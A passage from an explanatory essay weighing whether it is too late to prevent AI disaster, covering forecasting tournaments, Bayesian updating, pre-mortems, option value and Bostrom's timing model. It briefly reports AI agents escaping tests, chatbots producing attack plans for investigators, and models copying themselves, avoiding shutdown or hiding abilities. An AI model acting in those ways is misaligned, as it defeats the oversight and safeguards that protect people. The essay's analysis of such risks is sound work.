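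Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which forecaster was right, because even the pessimist thought survival was four times as likely as extinction. Someone who started with even odds between the two forecasters, and who counts survival as evidence, would then put the probability that the optimist was right at only 56%.

So people have to score forecasts of nearer events instead. An event is useful for this if its outcome will be known within a few years, people will still be alive to score the forecasts, and the two sides give it clearly different probabilities. It must also have some connection with extinction, which most candidates lack. For example, someone who forecasts next year's chip sales well may know nothing about what goals a superintelligence would have.

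### How the forecasters of 2022 did on AI

The 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed so widely about extinction, is the largest test of this kind so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part, and outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI. This table gives the probability they had assigned to what actually happened:

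| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

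For the Olympiad, those forecasts would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

The experts had also given higher estimates of extinction from AI, but the four outcomes don't show that those estimates were more accurate. All four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On the resolved questions as a whole, experts answering in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Rapid progress supports only the first step of the argument for extinction, that someone will build very capable AI, and is not evidence about the goals that AI would have.

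The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Adjusting all the technology forecasts to assume faster progress, based on the AI results, would have made these less accurate.

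Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't beat the trend formula. Anyone who judges that it is too late because AI will suddenly speed up, or not too late because it will suddenly stall, should therefore explain why the trend will break.

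People's accuracy on the near-term questions also had no clear relation to their views on extinction, with all correlations close to zero. The best short-term forecasters did not agree about the long term, so others cannot settle the question by deferring to them. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view of forecasts of human-level AI, where too few predictions have come due to check anyone's reliability.

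The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts for its project to look for better questions. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

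The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They took this attention as a sign that the danger had become more preventable.

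The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer could be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

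There is an arithmetical reason the effect is so small. The institute gives the example of a worried participant at 25% who names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises only to 29.7%. The two results have to average out to the starting estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because someone who already expected to be more worried next year ought to be more worried now. Surprising events can change minds a lot, but they are unlikely, so the expected size of the change is small.

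The two sides also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. Evidence that persuades one side may therefore not persuade the other. Economic effects and most measures of AI's general ability come up often in public arguments, but they would have done little to change either side's view.

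Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Such a sceptic might well support the same research as a worried expert, but would see no reason to think that time is running out.

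The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent everyone, and the institute found the worried ones largely through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), mentions "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. But participants in such projects commonly hold to their views. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other fields whether working with an opponent had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

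The project also predates the AI agents of 2026. Last summer's break-ins are close to the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics asked for, although an agent that escapes from a test hasn't necessarily copied itself or resisted shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again now would be very useful.

### How much one event should change an estimate

Suppose two people both give even odds to "it is too late to prevent the disaster" and "people can still prevent it". They agree to watch for one event. Before the end of 2027, at least two rival AI companies stop training their most advanced models at the same time, and outsiders confirm it. They think this has a 20% chance of happening if it is too late and a 70% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, the new probability of "too late" is

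(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

If the deadline passes without a joint pause, the same method gives 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. People who would find a pause encouraging can't consistently ignore its absence.

The starting point still matters, because someone who began 90% sure that it was too late would still be 72% sure after the pause. A second and third event would lower that further, but only if they were independent evidence. Three pauses by the same companies after the same accident are hardly more informative than one.

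Each person has to write down the two probabilities before the event. Suppose one of them decides afterwards that the companies would have had a 60% chance of pausing even if it were too late, because a pause is good publicity. His probability that it is too late then ends at 46% instead of 22%. He may be right about the publicity, but it is suspicious that he thought of it only when he needed it to defend his view.

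In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, and publicly re-examined his own position, which few commentators do. He mentioned reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, "which seems like the system working". That may be right, but a pessimist could cite the same strain as proof that the system is failing. Unless the two had agreed beforehand how much strain would count as failure, the reports can't change either one's mind.

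### The pre-mortem

Waiting for events is a poor way to learn about disasters, since the most informative event is the disaster itself. One way to learn something earlier is a *pre-mortem*, a project-planning method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Team members imagine that their plan has failed, then explain how it happened. People who hesitate to criticise a plan that might work find it easier to explain a failure they have been told to assume.

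*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a biological, chemical or cyber attack carried out with AI. The paper, which the Belfer Center published on 15 October, works back from the attack through the life of an AI model to identify mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen. Casper told Pazzanese that the recent break-ins did not prompt the work. He hopes it will help prevent an attack, or at least lead to a better-informed debate after the first so that there isn't a second or third.

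Casper and colleagues think it is not too late to prevent serious harm from AI, provided that AI companies take decisive action now, because they think the choices companies and governments are making will largely determine what happens. For open-weight models, companies have to act before they publish the weights.

However, the method makes "not too late" a likely answer. Anyone who traces the choices behind a disaster will find some, and each will look as if somebody could have made it differently. A fairer exercise would add a second story, in which companies and governments took the recommended measures and the attack happened anyway. The measures may be too weak if that story is easy to write, but if it requires several unlikely coincidences, we have better reason to think the measures would work.

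Unlike most warnings about AI, the nine predictions are falsifiable. But they are about how an attack would happen, so nobody can check them until there is one. Even then, checking them would not show whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

Other specialists expect AI to change terrorism less dramatically. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by a Washington think tank, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It considers propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, gives reasons for more concern. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, has interviewed former members of Boko Haram, who told her that they started using AI years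 ago. She also cites the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, which reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

These findings are compatible with "not too late", because all four chatbots run on their makers' computers and their makers can repair them. But they also suggest that companies are not taking the decisive action that the answer depends on.

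A pre-mortem also doesn't provide a probability. Carpenter and colleagues would get one by asking insurance underwriters to estimate the likelihood and cost of each imagined disaster. A federal programme already requires American insurers to do something similar for terrorism, by estimating their losses from specific attacks that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If underwriters gave an imagined attack a one in 500 chance per year and a cost of $100 billion, its expected cost would be $200 million a year, whereas an analyst who relied on past cases would put it at zero.

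Carpenter and colleagues insist on keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is. They expect the process to curb pessimism as well as complacency, since an underwriter can also conclude that a frightening story is very improbable. The process would work best for disasters that cost money and leave an insurer able to pay, so it is of little use for judging the risk of extinction.

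### Signs to watch for

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose concrete triggers for rethinking their assumptions. In one of their examples, anyone who had assumed that powerful AI was a long way off would need to reconsider once AI systems automated more than half of AI research.

The tables below give four signs for each of the two claims, with a date by which to check them. Some are much stronger evidence than others. American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres by 2028 would be a great surprise, so their presence would be much stronger evidence than their absence. The EU's rules have a legal starting date, so another postponement would be more informative than a start on time. The signs for the second claim mostly concern whether people can still act together and how close the danger is. None of them can establish that the measures people take would be enough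 to avoid extinction.

**Claim: further serious damage to society is now unavoidable**

| Check by | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The four chatbots still produce viable attack plans for government investigators | They refuse, and investigators can't easily get around the refusals |
| 2 December 2027 | EU lawmakers have again postponed the high-risk rules for benefits and education | The rules apply on time |
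| End of 2027 | A new edition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes real-world manipulation with AI as widespread | It still describes such manipulation as documented but not widespread |
| End of 2028 | Clearview still holds British residents' faces, whatever the courts have ruled | Clearview has deleted them, and the regulator has confirmed it |

**Claim: people can still prevent extinction**

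| Check by | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | The White House accord's minimum standards are specific enough for a company to fail an audit | The standards are late, or so vague that every company passes |
| End of 2027 | Two rival companies pause frontier training at the same time, and outsiders confirm it | AI does more than half of the research at a leading company, and no joint pause has happened |
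| End of 2028 | The United States and China let each other's inspectors into their AI data centres | The weights of a model that its own developer considers critically dangerous are public |
| End of 2030 | METR or a similar group has looked hard for models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and found none | Such a group has found one |

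## Deciding what to do when it is unclear whether it is too late

Most of these signs won't appear until 2027 or later, and people have to decide what to do before then. They could give up while prevention would still work, or keep putting resources into prevention after it has stopped working. These mistakes are rarely equally harmful, so it can be right to act on the less likely possibility.

### What each mistake costs

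Suppose a foundation has $100 million. If it isn't too late, spending the money on prevention would lower the probability of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average. If it is too late, the money achieves nothing. Spent on health care, it would save 20,000 lives either way. (All these figures are invented.)

| Lives saved on average | It isn't too late | It is too late |
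|---|---|---|
| Money goes to prevention | 800,000 | 0 |
| Money goes to health care | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Giving up wrongly would cost 780,000 lives, while persisting wrongly would cost 20,000. If the foundation's directors are 80% sure that it is too late, prevention keeps a fifth of its value, or 160,000 lives, and is still eight times as good as health care. In general, if prevention is worth B when it works and the best other use of the effort is worth A, giving up makes sense only when the probability that it is too late is above

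1 − A/B

which in the example is 97.5%. The answer depends heavily on A. If prevention would save only 60,000 lives when it works, a fifth of that is 12,000, and the directors should choose health care. Someone who is 80% sure that it is too late should therefore carry on only if prevention, when it works, is worth more than five times the best alternative.

When it may be too late to undo a social harm, there is often a good alternative. For example, a regulator who is 80% sure that Clearview will never delete its photographs may protect people's privacy more by stopping organisations in the regulator's own country from searching them than by trying to force Clearview to delete them.

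Giving up is also harder to reverse than persisting. A research team that continues for another year can still disband afterward, but a disbanded team may need several years to form again.

### Tiny probabilities and harmful measures

The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause terrible harm unless he is given five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth makes the expected loss from refusing greater than five dollars.

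In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers an AI model whose release would have a one in a million chance of killing everyone. On average, releasing it would kill 8,000 people. Counting the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future raises that average to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. Häggström, a mathematician, gives the first figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether multiplying probabilities by deaths in this way is valid.

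Acting on a small probability can be reasonable. Speyer's talk *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. But people have long records of car crashes, while nobody can distinguish a one in a million chance of preventing extinction from a one in a billion chance. A 20% chance that it isn't too late is far larger than either, although it is also a guess.

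Measures with harmful side effects are a more practical problem, because those side effects matter more when people think the measure is less likely to still work. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points if it isn't too late, but would also cause a conflict that adds two points in either case. Someone who is 80% sure that it is too late should expect the treaty to raise the risk by one point (2 − 0.2 × 5).

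Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. He gives no probabilities, so the list doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good, but it is useful to anyone designing a pause.

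### Keeping options open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, described a reason to postpone irreversible decisions. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't restore it after learning that the valley was precious, but if it waits, it can still build the dam. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

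Suppose an AI company can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing now brings $10 billion of benefits in the first year. After that, there is a 60% chance that the model is harmless and brings another $50 billion, and a 40% chance that criminals use it to do $60 billion of damage.

| Choice | Average result, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 16 |
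| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the model is dangerous, publish only if it isn't | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |

Publishing now is worth 16, so a company that compared it only with never publishing would publish. But waiting and learning is worth 30. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how two easily confused quantities are related. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to a company that waits, which is 30 − 6 = 24, where 6 is the value of waiting without learning. The net gain from waiting is only 30 − 16 = 14, because the company gives up the first year's benefits.

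The argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the company could recall the weights, it should publish now and withdraw them if they turned out to be dangerous, for an average of 40. If it would learn nothing from a year of testing, it should also publish now. But an imperfect test may be enough. If the test never fails a harmless model, waiting is better as long as the test catches more than about 42% of dangerous ones.

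People usually cite option value as a reason to delay AI, but it can also be a reason to delay regulation because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. Dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them could take a decade or more to reverse, so a government that expects much better evidence next year has a reason to wait. It has hardly any reason to wait before requiring companies to report accidents, because it can repeal the requirement.

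| Step | Can people undo it? | What option value favours |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a new frontier model's weights | No | Delaying AI |
| Replacing an agency's caseworkers with AI | Slowly and at a cost | Delaying AI |
| Making companies report accidents | Yes, by repealing the rule | Regulating now |
| Pausing training for six months | Mostly, if the pause has a firm end date | Pausing now, if people would learn something useful |
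| Dismantling chip factories | Only over a decade or more | Delaying regulation |

This is also why Barnett's advice to act early is most convincing for cheap measures. But waiting for evidence before regulating makes sense only if the evidence would arrive before the harm. A government that waits a year to learn whether a model is dangerous gains nothing if somebody publishes the model's weights in the meantime.

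### The lives lost by waiting

Delaying AI may also cause irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill people. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

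His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

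He then allows people to wait while research makes the launch safer. Call the risk of a launch today p, and let r be the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. It gives these results:

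| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Under the model, waiting makes little sense if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it quickly. Someone who shares Irving's view that the odds are about even, and who thinks research could cut the risk by a tenth each year, would wait more than nine years, even after counting every death during the wait. The model therefore doesn't justify launching immediately regardless of the danger. But after those nine years, launching would still be the best choice under the model despite a 19% chance of killing everyone.

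The more detailed versions of Bostrom's analysis assume that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. Under these versions, the best course is often to move quickly until AI is ready to deploy, then pause for months or a few years. That advice assumes that people can study a very powerful system without losing control of it, and that competitors will let them pause. Bostrom acknowledges that leads between companies are now only a few months, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

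In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves out what they want for future generations. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Häggström's 2025 paper cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a limit like that to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, extinction would be more likely than survival.

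The objection about future generations greatly changes the numbers. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending it, and a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is almost 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 0.9% instead of 19%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs dangers in a similar way, and he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity.

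In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the paper leaves out important factors, and that his planned analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction "might never get done". The paper is still a good reply to anyone who thinks delay does no harm. An unnecessary ten-year halt could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, so mistakenly persisting with prevention can do far more harm than wasting a foundation's grant.

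### Which work to do when little time is left

People who decide to carry on must also decide what kind of work to do. In July 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it.

Direct research on a risk tends to be more valuable when the risk is near, because people can predict the near future better than the distant future. Someone who studies AI safety decades in advance may choose the wrong problem or solve one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done close to the danger.

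Other work is better done early. Changing direction helps more when more of the work is still ahead, and people who gain skills or political influence sooner can use them for longer. The effect of recruiting can also multiply as a movement grows. If an hour of recruiting today adds one hour of work a year, and the movement grows by 20% a year, that addition becomes about 95 hours a year after 25 years, unless growth levels off first.

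Some research also needs an early start because each stage depends on the one before. Ord calls this *serial depth*, and it is the consideration whose importance he is least certain of. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gives the example of arms control negotiators, who eventually worked out that a country could prove it had destroyed weapons by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people come up with ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time.

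He originally advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth. Experts at the time gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, though the most cited researchers put the date at 2050. With two years left instead of 25, the recruiter's hour yields only 1.4 hours of work, so most people should do direct work with the skills, money and influence they already have. They can also see the danger better now that researchers can study real agents that break out of tests. Long chains of research are worth starting only if people can shorten them or begin immediately.

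Nobody knows whether two years are left. A student who gives even odds to two years and to twenty shouldn't plan for the average of eleven, which is too slow if two years are left and unnecessarily hurried if twenty are. A large movement can prepare for both by having some people draft emergency rules while others train.

### Whether saying "too late" makes it true

The claim that it is too late can discourage the people who would have to act. The researcher in the earlier example estimated an overall risk of 40%, based on a one in four chance that the measures against it would be adopted. If discouragement cut that chance to one in twenty, her estimate would rise to 48%. The claim would still be false, and would become true only if people stayed discouraged until the point of no return had passed.

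Fatalism does the most damage to measures that need many participants. A government that expects no other country to join a treaty has little reason to sign it, and its refusal then confirms other governments' fear that countries won't join. By contrast, if an engineer at a company with good safeguards becomes fatalistic, the only loss may be some of the work she would have done.

Evidence about how much fatalism discourages people is thin. A 2022 post, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail, but its author is unsure how large the effect is. Pessimism can also change what people work on. MIRI had long done technical research on alignment but became very pessimistic about solving it in time, and by 2024 it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

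That post was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had argued on 1 April 2022 that humanity was almost certain to fail but that people should keep working anyway. His post was partly an April Fools' joke, though according to the reply he had made most of the same points seriously on other days. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that he was trying to help people who care only about whether humanity survives, and who lose heart when nothing they do makes survival likely. They can try to change their psychology, which is hard, or talk themselves into believing that they will probably succeed. Yudkowsky proposed that they instead aim to improve the log odds of survival, which he called dying with more dignity.

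The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds counts as one "bit". Raising the probability from 0.001% to 0.002% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%. Counting in bits gives people a reason to prefer a slightly better plan even when both plans will probably fail. But bits are a poor measure of how much good a plan does, since the increase from 33% to 50% is about 17,000 times as large in percentage points as the increase from 0.001% to 0.002%.

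People can also misuse this goal. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One plan would certainly raise it to 2%, and another has a one in ten chance of raising it to 50% but otherwise does nothing. The first plan gains one bit and the second gains only about two-thirds of a bit on average, yet the second gives humanity a higher overall chance of survival, 5.9%. The goal works only if people calculate bits from the overall chance of survival instead of averaging the bits across outcomes.

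Yudkowsky's practical argument is better. He expected any survival to come from a development nobody had predicted, and thought people could use it only if they had already done the research and kept an accurate view of their situation. He therefore opposed betting everything on an unlikely scheme just because everyone would otherwise die. He argued that people who make several such bets are soon planning for an imaginary world, and that desperate schemes often do harm.

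The reply accepts his strategy but criticizes its name and proposes one from card games, where a losing player "plays to her outs" by preparing for the few cards that could still save her. Commenters answered that, unlike card players, who know which cards are left, people facing AI don't know all the ways they might survive. Somebody who wrongly thinks only one way remains might take terrible risks for it, and doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem.

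Speyer raises a different objection. If the odds of success were almost zero, continuing to work for the sake of a wonderful future would be another case of Pascal's mugging, and people might reasonably enjoy the time they have left instead. But he doubts that clear thinking leads to odds that low, because so much about AI is still unknown. Yudkowsky's case for continuing to work is therefore strongest for people who are pessimistic but not nearly certain of failure.

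### Present harms and extinction

Some people would rather focus on the harm AI is already doing, and think that talk of extinction gets in the way. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark suggests that AI companies might encourage such talk because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms.

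Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

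The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential harms.

One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The margin of error in that experiment was about 0.3 points, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely but a small one remains possible.

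These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few headlines about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They don't test the effect of years of coverage, or whether ministers, journalists and donors spend less time and money on present harms when they turn to extinction. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". It is easier to worry about both problems than to fund both, because money a donor gives to one is no longer available for the other.

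Several measures would help with both:

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious accidents | Regulators can connect cases that each victim sees alone | Governments hear about escaped agents sooner |
| Outside auditors can delay a release | They can find dangerous advice or unfair decisions first | They can check for dangerous abilities and weak security |
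| The law protects whistleblowers | Officials can expose a faulty benefits system | Researchers can expose hidden training runs or failed safeguards |
| Organisations keep staff who can work without AI | An agency can withdraw a bad system | People can still afford to switch AI off |

Whether a measure helps with both existing harms and the risk of extinction depends on its details. An auditor who checks only for discrimination won't notice that a model is hiding its abilities, and an accident report that a company sends only to a security agency won't help a family accused of fraud. Other measures serve only one aim, such as compensating the victims of Robodebt or limiting training compute to prevent extinction. A government with money for only one of these has to compare what each would achieve, including the chance that the compute limit is already too late.
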